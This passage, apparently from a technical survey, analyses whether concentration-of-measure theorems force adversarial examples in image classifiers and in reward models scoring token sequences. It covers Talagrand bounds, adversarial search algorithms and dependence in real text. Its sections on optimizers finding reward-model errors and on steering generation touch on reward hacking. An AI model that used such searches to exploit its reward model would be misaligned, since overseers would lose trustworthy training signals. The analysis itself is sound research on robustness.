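| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

An example shows why a flat boundary does so well. Suppose a classifier errs only on the brightest 5% of images. An adversary who can change each pixel value by 8/255, or about 0.03, can raise an image's average brightness by at most 0.03. Photographs range from very dark to very bright, so the adversary can push only those already close to the brightest 5% into that group. If the images were instead pure noise, with 3,072 independent pixel values, their average brightness would have a standard deviation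 of only about 0.005, and the same adversary could push practically any of them into the brightest 5%. The theorems describe the noise well, but photographs vary much more in average brightness because their pixels rise and fall together.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' weakness on these benchmarks. The MNIST network had seemed to be near the limit, but by their figures it is not. Shafahi and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10 looks weaker too. Mahloujifar and colleagues, who also used straight-line distance, had already found a region that held 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images and only 5.8% when widened by 0.49.

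Both groups acknowledge that a robust error region is not the same as a robust classifier. Building the classifier would require knowing the correct label for every image outside the region, and there may be no practical way to learn those labels. The search could also put the errors anywhere, including on images whose labels nobody would dispute. And these images are tiny, so the estimates don't show what happens at higher resolution.

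### What trained networks achieve now

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved a good deal since 2018. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 networks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for changes of up to 8/255. The best of them classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. It therefore fails on about 25% of images under attack, less than half the 2018 network's rate. The estimate of 6.3% by Prescott and colleagues, for a slightly lower base error, is still far below 25%.

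The leaderboard also allows a more direct test of the theory. If concentration of measure limited these networks' robustness, that robustness would depend mostly on base error, as it did for the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on spheres. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) includes an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none of them under attack. The best network on the leaderboard makes slightly more errors without an attack but still classifies three quarters of the images correctly under attack, so base error cannot explain the difference in robustness.

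The robust networks on this benchmark usually make more ordinary errors than non-robust ones. Bunzel compared 41 of the 98 networks with ordinary networks of identical design and found that the robust ones were about 8 percentage points less accurate on average. They are more robust because their errors lie farther from typical images, which would be impossible if almost every image had to have an error nearby.

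### A robust classifier requires low-volume data

Pal and colleagues approach the question from the other end and ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They scale the images to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier is correct, even after any straight-line change of up to ε, on all but a share δ of the data. Then for at least one class, all but a share δ of the probability lies in a set whose volume is at most

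C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, something similar holds for all of them, with a weaker guarantee on the share.

The proof uses the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. An image is safe only if it is inside the region for its class and at least ε from the boundary, and removing a layer of thickness ε from the region removes nearly all of its volume. A ball in 3,072 dimensions keeps only 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%. The safe images all lie in what remains, so if most images in a class are safe, most of the class lies in a tiny volume.

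Pal and colleagues then argue that natural images must be low-volume because human vision is a robust classifier. People recognize what is in a photograph with few mistakes, and small changes to its pixels do not mislead them. The theorem covers any classifier, including human vision. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees little for low-volume data.

This argument is persuasive, but the evidence for human robustness is mostly indirect. Salvatore and colleagues say that the changes that fool neural networks do not fool people. But researchers can calculate the most harmful change for a network and not for a person, so changes designed for human eyes might fool people more effectively. The networks on the leaderboard provide more direct evidence because researchers have attacked them. If a network withstands attack on 75% of images, the data must also be low-volume, unless stronger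 attacks would break the network.

People also make mistakes, for instance by taking a badly written 5 for a 6. Pal and colleagues see this as a sign that theorems based on the base error leave something out, because people have a base error and are robust anyway. A simpler reading is that those theorems are correct and that images do not have concentration of measure at small distances, which agrees with the estimates from samples. (If the right answer is by definition whatever people see, people have no base error, and the theorems do not apply to them at all.)

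Pal and colleagues also give an example of a low-volume class that is well separated from the rest of the data. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P on a sphere of radius 1, packed ever more densely towards P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so U is infinite and the theorem about spheres doesn't guarantee adversarial examples, and a flat cut between the two classes gives a robust classifier. In 1,000 dimensions the cut could be 0.5 from P, since almost all of the second class lies much farther away. Almost every point in both classes would then be safe from changes of up to 0.4.

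### Higher resolution

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026) tests what happens to real images as their resolution rises. It uses photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. The researchers shrank the same images to several sizes, which changed the dimension but not the subject.

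To estimate a class's volume, they drew the smallest box around its images with sides along the main directions of variation. If the volume is exp(−λn), where n is the dimension, then λ measures how quickly the volume shrinks as n grows. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume fell from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube to about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. The other two collections behaved similarly.

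These volumes make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless. For it to guarantee anything about the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, an adversary would have to change the numbers by about half their full range on average (as a root mean square). Real attacks change them by 1% or less. The exact volumes are uncertain because each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand images, too few to fill a box in so many dimensions. The researchers added flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies until each class had at least 30,000 images, but they describe these copies as a numerical device and do not treat them as a faithful sample of the class. Still, the bound fails by such a wide margin that moderate errors in the volumes would not change the conclusion.

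Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. The researchers trained 192 networks, using for each collection four designs, four defenses (counting no defense as one) and four resolutions. They took the most robust network at each resolution and measured the mean squared change per number that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, that change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

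The paper leaves open whether the cause lies in geometry, in the data or in the networks. The enlarged-digit argument suggests that it lies in the networks. A classifier for large photographs could first average them down to 64 by 64 pixels and then apply the small classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so by that measure this classifier would be at least as hard to fool as the small one. It would be at least as accurate too, though it might miss details that a classifier could use at full resolution. Classifiers therefore need not, in principle, be more vulnerable at high resolution, even if the usual training makes them so.

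The same study looked at attacks that must produce one particular label. These are closer to what an optimizer does to a reward model, because the optimizer gains only from responses that score too high. The researchers extended the theorem about cubes to this case. They proved that, in high dimensions, requiring a particular label adds almost nothing to the distance an attack must cover, as long as every label covers a fair share of the space. The extended theorem needs the same limit on density, so we can conclude little from it about real images. In the experiments, forcing a chosen label took, on average over the labels, 2 to 4 times the mean squared change of an unrestricted attack.

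### How much of image space a network accepts

If the data leave room for robust classifiers, the weakness of actual networks needs another explanation. Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks accept far too many images as members of each class. They collected images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. Each search began with random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using the participation ratio

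(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th main direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and equals the number of directions if the variation is the same along each.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the accepted images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10. With larger images, the accepted ones filled more than 130,000 dimensions and real photographs about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave similar results, even when the caption was a string of random letters. Most of the accepted images look like noise to a person.

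Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point. In a simplified model where the accepted images form an ellipsoid, each added dimension subtracts about 1/6 from the expected squared distance to a random image. The model therefore predicts that networks whose accepted images span fewer dimensions are more robust. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the accepted images lay further from random starting points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250. In a few classes where the ratio was unusually low, around 80 to 140, some accepted images were recognizable as a deer, a dog or a horse.

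The search method weakens the correlation as evidence of a cause. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, so the images collected from it have a high dimension because they are still almost pure noise. A robust network requires a larger adjustment, which leaves less of the noise. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects robustness.

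This finding is about trained networks and does not prove that adversarial examples are inevitable. Different training produced networks with much lower dimensions, and nothing in the argument rules out further progress. Salvatore and colleagues present this as an advantage of their account over the concentration theorems, since developers can change what a network accepts but not the dimension of its inputs.

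They made no such measurements for text, but they suspect that good behavior across all possible texts and images may be even harder to achieve than robust image classification. They expect that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences would lead a language model to predict it with high probability. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), who used adversarial text to make language models give better grades. If reward models also give high scores to vast amounts of gibberish, an unrestricted optimizer would have many errors to find, though not necessarily near ordinary responses.

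## The theorem for token sequences when distance counts changed tokens

An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces a whole token. The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues can still apply to text because it covers distances that rise in whole steps, such as Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ). Whether it does depends on whether changing a modest number of tokens can turn most texts into members of any given fair-sized set. This is possible for long texts whose tokens are independent of one another.

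### A bound for independent tokens

Tokens are independent when the token at one position gives no information about the tokens at the other positions. Tokens in real text depend strongly on one another, so the numbers below apply to an idealized case.

Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, studied how quickly sets grow in spaces built from independent parts. Mahloujifar and colleagues use one of Talagrand's bounds. For any set S of texts that are n tokens long,

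P(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / P(S)

where P is probability and S_b contains every text that changing at most b tokens would turn into a member of S. The size of the vocabulary does not appear. Some tokens may be far more common than others, and each position may have its own distribution.

Let S be the error region of a reward model with a base error of 1%. The bound guarantees that S_b holds at least 99% of all texts once exp(−b²/n) is at most 0.01 × 0.01, which happens when b is at least √(n · ln 10,000), or about 3.03√n.

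| Tokens in the text | Changes that bring 99% of texts to an error | Share of the tokens | Average distance to an error, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 31% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | 48 |
| 10,000 | 304 | 3.0% | 152 |

Making the reward model much more accurate adds little protection. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, cutting the base error from 1% to one in a million raises the figure only from 96 to 136 changed tokens.

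### Where the square root comes from

The last column of the table comes from a short argument that Mahloujifar and colleagues use, and one more step gives the second column.

1. For any text, let f be the smallest number of tokens that must change to produce an error. Changing one token changes f by at most 1.
2. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to any such quantity when the n tokens are independent. The chance that f falls b or more below its average is at most exp(−2b²/n), and the same limit holds for rising b or more above it.
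3. Texts in the error region have f = 0, so they fall below the average by the whole of the average, a. They make up 1% of all texts. So 0.01 is at most exp(−2a²/n), which means that a is at most 1.52√n.
4. By the same inequality, no more than 1% of texts have an f that exceeds the average by another 1.52√n. The other 99% therefore lie within 3.03√n of an error.

A sum of n independent contributions varies by about √n, because most of the ups and downs cancel. The distance from a text of n tokens to the error region also varies by about √n. If 1% of texts have a distance of zero, then the average distance cannot be far above zero compared with √n, and hardly any texts can be far above the average.

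For texts of 1,000 tokens, this argument guarantees that 25% lie within 60 changes of an error, 62% within 70 and 87% within 80. It guarantees nothing for an adversary who can make only five changes.

### How near is near?

The theorem is weak for short answers. Changing 31 tokens out of 100 rewrites nearly a third of the text, and for answers of 11 tokens or fewer, the number of changes given by the formula covers every token. The share of tokens changed falls as 1/√n, so the guarantee is stronger for long answers. Even then, 304 tokens is about the length of a long paragraph, although the changes might be scattered over many pages.

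A better proof could not improve these figures much. Diochnos and colleagues had already studied the simplest case, strings of random bits, where the sets that grow most slowly are known to be Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most a certain number of 1s. For a base error of 1%, they calculate that about 2.34√n changes are enough to bring 99% of strings to an error, or 74 changes in a string of 1,000 bits.

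The same example works for tokens. Divide the vocabulary into two halves so that each token is equally likely to come from either. Suppose the reward model errs on the 1% of texts with the fewest tokens from the first half. A 1,000-token text typically has about 500 such tokens, give or take 16, so the errors are the texts with fewer than about 463. An adversary then needs about 74 changes to be able to reach an error from 99% of texts, so the true number for 1,000 tokens lies between 74 and 96. An adversary limited to five changes would raise the error rate only from 1% to about 2%.

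Most error regions are easier to reach than this one. For example, if the reward model errs whenever the last token is a certain word, and 1% of texts end with that word, changing one token is always enough to cause an error. The theorem only limits how far away errors can be, so they may be much closer.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images in which an adversary may change a few of the numbers by any amount. The assumptions are the same as in their theorem about cubes, including the density limit U. An adversary who changes at most b of the n numbers can then alter the label of at least

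1 − 2U · exp(−b²/n)

of the class, counting images that the classifier already gets wrong. For a small color image with 3,072 numbers and U = 1, changing 128 of them is enough for 99% of the class. Taking U = 2²⁰⁰, as in the earlier example of a class with 200 restricted numbers, raises this to 665. That is 22% of the numbers, so the guarantee is weaker but still means something.

### Insertions and deletions

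Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length, and it is very large for some trivial edits. If someone deletes the first word of a long answer and adds a word at the end, nearly every position holds a different token. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counts this as two edits.

The theorem also applies to edit distance. Substituting the tokens that differ turns any text into another of the same length, so the edit distance between them is never larger than the Hamming distance. Every text within 96 substitutions of an error is therefore within 96 edits of one, and the figures in the table still hold as upper limits.

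The true edit distance may be much smaller. Insertions and deletions can also reach errors of other lengths, and an insertion keeps all the original tokens. The theorem does not use either fact. It applies to one length at a time, and its base error is the error rate at that length. If a reward model erred only on long answers, the theorem would show nothing about short ones.

### What kind of text the neighbor is

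The theorem doesn't depend on the many strings of gibberish that a reward model may misjudge. Texts that the distribution never produces have probability zero, so removing them from the error region leaves its probability at 1%. The bound then applies to the smaller region, and the error it guarantees is a text that the distribution could have produced.

Requiring the neighbor to meet stricter conditions adds only a few changes. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is odd in some way, such as being unusually repetitive. Removing the odd texts leaves an error region with a probability of at least 0.9%, and the number of changes needed in 1,000 tokens rises from 96 to 97. The theorem also covers scores that are too high, the errors that matter most when a language model trains on the scores. If only half of the errors are of this kind, an adversary needs 100 changes to reach one.

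When tokens are independent, a typical text is a random jumble of words, and so is its neighbor. The argument about removing texts works for any distribution, but it gives readable neighbors only if the distribution produces readable text and still has concentration of measure.

Because the theorem uses the error-region definition, the neighbor has its own true score and may differ in meaning from the original. For example, the original might give a safe dose of a medicine and the neighbor a dangerous one. The neighbor might also answer a different question, and the reward model might misjudge it for reasons unrelated to the original.

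Diochnos and colleagues call the assumption that nearby inputs have the same right answer "truth proximity". Two texts that differ in a tenth of their tokens may well violate it. The theorem therefore does not show that a reward model gives different scores to two answers that mean the same thing. Showing that would require a distance under which nearby texts have the same meaning.

### From existence to search

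Talagrand's bound gives no way to find the nearby error, so a reward model might still be safe in practice if the search took too long. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that this difficulty does not protect a model when the parts of its input are independent. In that case, an algorithm can find the error in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

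In terms of text, their algorithm works through the tokens from left to right. At each point, it estimates the chance that the text will end up in the error region if the tokens so far stay fixed and the rest are random. It then applies three rules:

- If some token in the next position would raise this chance by at least a threshold τ, put that token there.
- If there is no such token, but the token already in that position lowers the chance by τ or more, replace it with the best alternative found.
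- Otherwise, leave the token alone.

Once the last token is fixed, the chance of an error is either 0 or 1, because the finished text either is an error or isn't. The replacements raise this chance. Each unchanged token moves it up or down by less than about τ, and these small moves mostly cancel. If τ is small enough, they almost never bring the chance down to 0.

The difficulty is that a chance of 1% leaves very little room for a fall. The threshold must be tiny, so the algorithm makes many replacements for small gains. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that the average number of changes is at most

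(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

for a base error μ and a target error rate ρ. Going from 1% to 99% gives about 460√n. This is more than n, the total number of tokens, unless the text is longer than about 212,000 tokens. For any ordinary response, the guarantee is therefore empty at these error rates.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this weakness by measuring changes in the chance as ratios. A fall from 1% to 0.5% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 50%, so the algorithm keeps a small chance from shrinking toward zero.

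For a text of 1,000 tokens and a base error of 1%, the best threshold in their analysis is a relative change of about 10% in the chance of an error, for example from 1% to 1.1%. Raising the chance from 1% to 100% multiplies it by 100, which takes about 48 steps of that size. The algorithm also has to make up for losses at the tokens it leaves alone, because a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves the chance 1% lower. Offsetting these losses takes at most another 48 replacements on average, for a total of 96. If the algorithm had the exact value of every chance, it would always end at an error.

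In practice, the algorithm estimates the chances by sampling, and it stops in the rare cases where a chance is too small to estimate. Etesami and colleagues prove that this version also runs in polynomial time. The number of changes it needs matches the existence bound up to a constant factor, which is the best any method can do. They also allow changes in different positions to have different weights, and the weight at one position can depend on the tokens before it.

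### What the search requires

The running time that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove for their algorithm is polynomial but impractical. It grows as n¹², and for 1,000 tokens and the error rates above it exceeds 10⁵⁶ steps. A real attacker could surely succeed with far fewer, but the proof gives no realistic estimate of how many.

The algorithm also needs a way to check whether each text it tries is an error. For a reward model, this requires the text's true score as well as the model's score. Telling a chance of 1% from one of 1.1% takes tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the algorithm must do something like this for several candidate tokens in every position. It would be impractical for people to supply that many true scores. A language model in training receives only the reward model's scores, so this algorithm does not describe how training finds errors. Still, the result rules out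 the hope that errors near random texts are always too hard to find.

Random editing would not find them. Etesami and colleagues illustrate this with strings of bits, where the target is the set of strings with fewer 1s than average. If a string has 10,000 bits, of which 5,100 are 1s, changing 101 of the 1s to 0s brings the count below the average of 5,000. Changing 300 bits at random typically moves the count by only about 17, so it almost never reaches the target. They also prove that an efficient search must adapt to what it has already found and test texts farther from the original than the error it is looking for. The algorithm above does both, and most of its random continuations are very different from the original text.

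Diochnos and colleagues note that their results, like the other bounds proved by then, do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. Etesami and colleagues write that their attacks "do not rule out the possibility of robust classifiers" for such data. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open which other spaces allow an efficient search.

In one extension, Etesami and colleagues drop the independence assumption and let each token depend on all the tokens before it, which is closer to how language models work. An adversary watches the text being written and can override a token at any point, and the process then continues from the new token. For the same base error, the number of overrides needed to reach an error is again proportional to √n.

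However, this result is about steering, and the final text need not be close to what the model would have written without the adversary. Suppose a language model's first token determines whether its response is in English or Welsh, 1% of its responses are in Welsh, and the reward model errs on all of the Welsh responses and none of the English ones. The adversary can cause an error by overriding the first token, but the resulting Welsh response shares almost no tokens with the English one it replaced, and no English response is close to one that the reward model gets wrong.

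## Whether real text is spread out enough for the theorem to apply

If texts consist of 1,000 independent tokens and the base error is 1%, then changing at most 96 tokens can produce an error in 99% of texts. But real tokens depend on one another. After "She flew to Los", for example, the next token is almost certainly "Angeles". Mathematicians have extended the bound to dependent sequences, but the stronger the dependence, the more tokens an adversary may need to change, and beyond a certain strength the bounds guarantee nothing.

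### Bounds that allow dependence

The simplest dependent sequence is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In 1996 Katalin Marton proved a bound for chains in which a token's influence fades with each step. The bound measures this fading with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

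Let ρ be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the next token after any two current tokens. Independent tokens have ρ = 0. Esposito and Mondelli (2023), in *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures*, give Marton's result in a form that applies to any set S of texts. If ρ is less than 1, the probability left outside the b-expansion of S is at most

exp( −(2/n) · [ (1 − ρ)·b − √(n · ln(1/P(S)) / 2) ]² )

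once b is large enough to make the square bracket positive. Here n is the number of tokens and P(S) is the probability of S. For large b the exponent is roughly −2(1 − ρ)²b²/n, so dependence weakens it by a factor of (1 − ρ)².

The number of changes is now 96 divided by 1 − ρ, which is still 96 for ρ = 0 but rises to 192 for ρ = 0.5 and 960 for ρ = 0.9. When ρ is above about 0.904, the number exceeds 1,000, the length of the text. In longer texts, ρ can be higher before this happens, but at ρ = 0.9, changing a tenth of the tokens is enough only if the text has at least about 92,000.

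For English, ρ is almost 1, because "San" and "Los" have almost no next tokens in common. English also isn't a Markov chain of this kind, since the next token depends on much more than the current one.

Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method*, proved a bound for sequences with any kind of memory:

P( |φ − Eφ| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −t² / (2nc²‖Δ‖²) )

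- φ is a number calculated from the text. Here it is the smallest number of tokens that must change to produce an error.
- Eφ is the average of φ over all texts, and t is a deviation from that average.
- n is the number of tokens, and c is the most that φ can change when one token changes. For a count of changed tokens, c = 1.
- Δ is a table with n rows and n columns. To fill in row i and a later column j, take two openings that agree up to token i − 1 and differ at token i. Compare the distributions of everything from token j to the end, and enter their total variation distance for the worst possible pair of openings. The diagonal entries are 1, and the entries below the diagonal are 0.
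- ‖Δ‖ is the largest row sum in the table.

A row sum measures how far one token's effect can reach. If changing a token affects only the next few, its row sum is small. In a Markov chain, no row sum exceeds 1/(1 − ρ).

The argument for independent tokens works here too. If 1% of texts are errors, then 99% of texts lie within 6.5 · ‖Δ‖ · √n changes of an error. For 1,000 tokens that is 206 · ‖Δ‖, which is less than the whole text only if ‖Δ‖ is below about 4.9. For 10,000 tokens, ‖Δ‖ must be below about 15. As texts get longer, the bound remains useful only if ‖Δ‖ grows more slowly than √n. Even with independent tokens, this bound gives 206 changes for 1,000 tokens instead of 96, and Kontorovich and Ramanan acknowledge that their constants are not the best possible.

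Now suppose one early token can change everything after it. Its row in Δ is then almost all 1s, so ‖Δ‖ is about n. Even for the largest possible deviation, t = n, the right-hand side is 2 · exp(−1/(2n)). This is greater than 1, so the bound doesn't limit the probability at all.

Text seems to be in this position. For example, a response might start "I will now repeat one word until the end:" and continue with either "yes" or "no". A capable language model will mostly keep repeating that word, so that single token determines nearly all the rest. Such an opening is extremely rare, but the table records the worst pair of openings, however unlikely they are.

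Other bounds require individual tokens to have limited influence on later ones. *Optimal Gaussian concentration bounds for stochastic chains of unbounded memory* (Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi, 2020) measures how much the distribution of the next token can change if only the token j places back changes, and adds up these influences for every j. If the sum is below 1, a bound like the one for independent tokens holds, with 96 replaced by 96/(1 − sum). Changing the previous token from "Los" to "San" changes the distribution of the next token so much that this influence alone is almost 1. The limit of 1 cannot be raised in general, because no such bound holds for some sequences of just two symbols whose influences add up to barely more than 1.

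The theorem in *Concentration Inequalities with Exchangeable Pairs* (Chatterjee, 2005) limits how much changing one token can affect the distribution of another when all the remaining tokens, on both sides, are fixed. In "She flew to San Diego on Monday", changing "Diego" to "Angeles" makes "Los" the likely token before it, and changing "San" to "Los" makes "Angeles" the likely token after it. These two influences alone bring Chatterjee's measure of dependence to about 1, and the theorem requires it to be less than 1.

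All these conditions concern the worst case, so a few fixed phrases are enough to violate them. A milder condition would average over texts. *Finitary coding and Gaussian concentration for random fields* (Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi, 2026) considers sequences that a rule produces from a stream of independent random numbers. The rule determines each symbol from a stretch of the stream, and the length of this stretch can vary. If the mean square of the length is finite, the sequence has the same kind of concentration as independent symbols. A language model also turns random numbers into text, and a very unusual opening would have little effect on an average. But if the first random number sets a topic that lasts to the end, every later token depends on it, however long the text is.

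### Half English, half French

Suppose half of a source's texts are in English, half are in French, and none mix the two. The English texts are then a set with probability one half. If a French text of 1,000 tokens matches the nearest English text in 50 positions, such as commas, numerals and names, turning it into English requires changing the other 950 tokens. To include the French half, the English set must therefore be widened to cover texts that differ from an English text in nearly every token.

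The concentration function α(b) therefore stays close to one half until b is nearly n, as it does for any two clusters separated by a wide gap, so the general theorem applies only to a reward model that is wrong about half the time. In Kontorovich and Ramanan's table, the first row is all 1s because the first token reveals the language.

*Metric and Mixing Sufficient Conditions for Concentration of Measure* (Kontorovich, 2018) gives a simple example of the same failure. A fair coin determines the first symbol, 0 or 1, and every later symbol copies it. The average of the symbols is then always 0 or 1, and never close to its expected value of 0.5.

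The parts need not be equal in size. If 1% of texts are in French and the rest in English, widening the set of English texts still misses the French ones. So α(b) cannot fall below 1% until b is nearly n, and the theorem implies nothing about a reward model with a base error of 0.5%. Many small parts weaken the theorem more than one does. If texts fall into 100 equally common parts, all far apart, any 50 of them make up half of the probability, and widening them misses the other half.

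Chazottes and colleagues (2026) show that such failures are unavoidable for mixtures. If an infinite sequence with the same statistics at every position has concentration of the strength discussed here, it must be ergodic, meaning that all the statistics of the source can be estimated from a single long sample. A mixture of English and French is not ergodic, because a sample in English gives no information about the French. They also prove that a finite-valued sequence with this concentration can be recoded, reversibly, as a sequence of independent symbols.

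Responses are finite, so these results apply to them only by analogy. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, point out that a language model is not ergodic if no other symbol can follow its end-of-text symbol.

### Concentration inside each part

Even though α(b) for the whole mixture is close to one half, the theorem may still apply within English and within French. Suppose that each language by itself had as much concentration as independent tokens, and that the reward model erred on 1% of the texts in each. Then 99% of the texts in each language would be within 96 changes of an error in the same language.

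This reply is sound, but it works only if the reward model makes errors in every part. A model that errs only on French texts may leave the English half safe. Concentration must also hold within each part, but English texts include recipes, computer programs and legal contracts, and turning a recipe into a contract takes a great many changes. Contracts also divide into leases, loans and so on. It is not clear that dividing texts further ever produces parts that are both spread out enough for the theorem to apply and large enough to contain errors.

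A theorem in the 2020 paper by Chazottes and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Suppose a single rule for choosing the next symbol can sustain two different regimes. A sequence that starts in one regime stays there, even though the rule always gives every symbol some minimum probability and the influence of the distant past fades. Chazottes and colleagues prove that neither regime, even by itself, has concentration as strong as that of independent symbols.

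A language model is also a single rule that continues English with English and French with French. The theorem concerns endless sequences, so it does not strictly apply to a language model. A model that sees only a fixed number of past tokens and gives every token a nonzero probability would eventually drift from one language to the other, so it has only one regime in the long run. Still, the result shows that separating a mixture into its parts does not guarantee concentration within each part.

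### How much more predictable is text than independent tokens?

One could also try to apply the theorem for independent tokens to real text by comparing the text directly with independent tokens. Esposito and Mondelli describe this as pretending that the variables are independent and accepting a weaker bound in return. A simple version of the weaker bound follows from Talagrand's bound. The calculation below is arithmetic from that bound, not a published result about text.

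Let P be the distribution of real texts of n tokens, and let Q be any product distribution over texts of the same length. Suppose that no text is more than e^(δn) times as probable under P as under Q, where δ is measured in nats per token. Suppose also that the reward model errs on a text drawn from P with probability 1%.

1. Under Q, the error region may be much rarer than 1%, but its probability is at least 0.01 · e^(−δn).
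2. Talagrand's bound applies to Q. The b-expansion of the error region leaves out at most 100 · exp(δn − b²/n) of the probability under Q.
3. Under P, the part left out may be up to e^(δn) times as probable. So at most 100 · exp(2δn − b²/n) of real texts lie farther than b from an error.

The last expression is small only if b is greater than √(2δ) · n. If δ is 0.01 nats per token, more than 14% of the tokens must change, and if δ is 0.1, about 45% must change. At half a nat, every token would have to change, so the argument is useful only if δ is below one half. Esposito and Mondelli's more general method has the same threshold.

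The penalty applies twice, in steps 1 and 3. If it applied only once, the limit would be one nat per token, so a distribution at least one nat per token more predictable than Q fails even that looser test.

For long texts, we only need to consider typical ones. The penalty is then the average number of nats per token by which P predicts text better than Q does. This penalty depends on the entropy of text, which is the average uncertainty about the next token given everything before it.

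Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, estimated this entropy for 925 stories that people posted on Reddit. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, to assign each token a probability given the preceding ones. The average of −ln(probability) was 2.56 nats per token. Apart from sampling error, the true entropy cannot be higher than this, because a better model would assign the stories higher probabilities.

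The crudest choice of Q makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. For a typical vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that gives 11.5 nats of uncertainty per token. Real text is about 9 nats per token more predictable than Q, 18 times the limit of half a nat.

A better choice draws each token independently at its natural frequency, so that "the" is common and "theorem" is rare. No product distribution gives real text a higher average log-probability than one that matches the text's token frequencies at every position. To pass the test, however, these independent tokens could have an entropy of at most 2.56 + 0.5 = 3.06 nats, the same as a uniform choice among about 21 tokens. The more generous limit of one nat raises that to about 35. Without context, English tokens are surely far less predictable than this.

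Measurements on bytes, the units in which computers store text, point the same way. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, studied Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A single byte without any context has an entropy of about 5 bits. After reading a million bytes, their language model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The difference is at least 2.6 bits, or 1.8 nats per byte, so text fails both versions of the test at this level too. (They also give a figure of under 1 bit with only seven bytes of context. But it comes from samples of 4,096 bytes, in which most strings of eight bytes occur only once, so it probably makes text look too predictable.)

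### What failing the test does not show

The proof doesn't work for text that fails the density test, but such text can still have concentration of measure. For example, consider an artificial language in which each text consists of 1,000 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 100,000, with each token written ten times in a row. These 10,000-token texts are more than 10 nats per token more predictable than texts of independent tokens, so they fail the test badly. But each text consists of 1,000 independent blocks, and the original theorem applies to blocks. With a base error of 1%, changing 96 blocks (960 tokens, or less than a tenth of the text) is enough to reach an error from 99% of texts.

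By contrast, an error-correcting code is an equally predictable language designed so that any two valid messages differ in many places. With the same vocabulary and an entropy of 2.56 nats per token, a code can have messages of 1,000 tokens that all differ from one another in at least 779 positions. Expanding any half of the messages to include everything within 778 changes still adds none of the other half, so α(b) is one half until b reaches 779.

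So we cannot tell from predictability alone whether text has concentration. Ordinary writing shares features with both languages. Replacing "big" with "large" usually gives another plausible text, whereas a single replacement in the code never does. But changing a character's name in one sentence of a story makes the story inconsistent unless the writer changes it everywhere else.

Esposito and Mondelli believe that the threshold in their method comes from their analysis rather than from concentration itself. Their method also works in a case where the other bounds are weak, a random walk that takes a step up or down at each moment. The walk's position always depends on every earlier step. Even so, Esposito and Mondelli's method gives an exponentially small probability for deviations where Kontorovich and Ramanan's bound gives only a constant.

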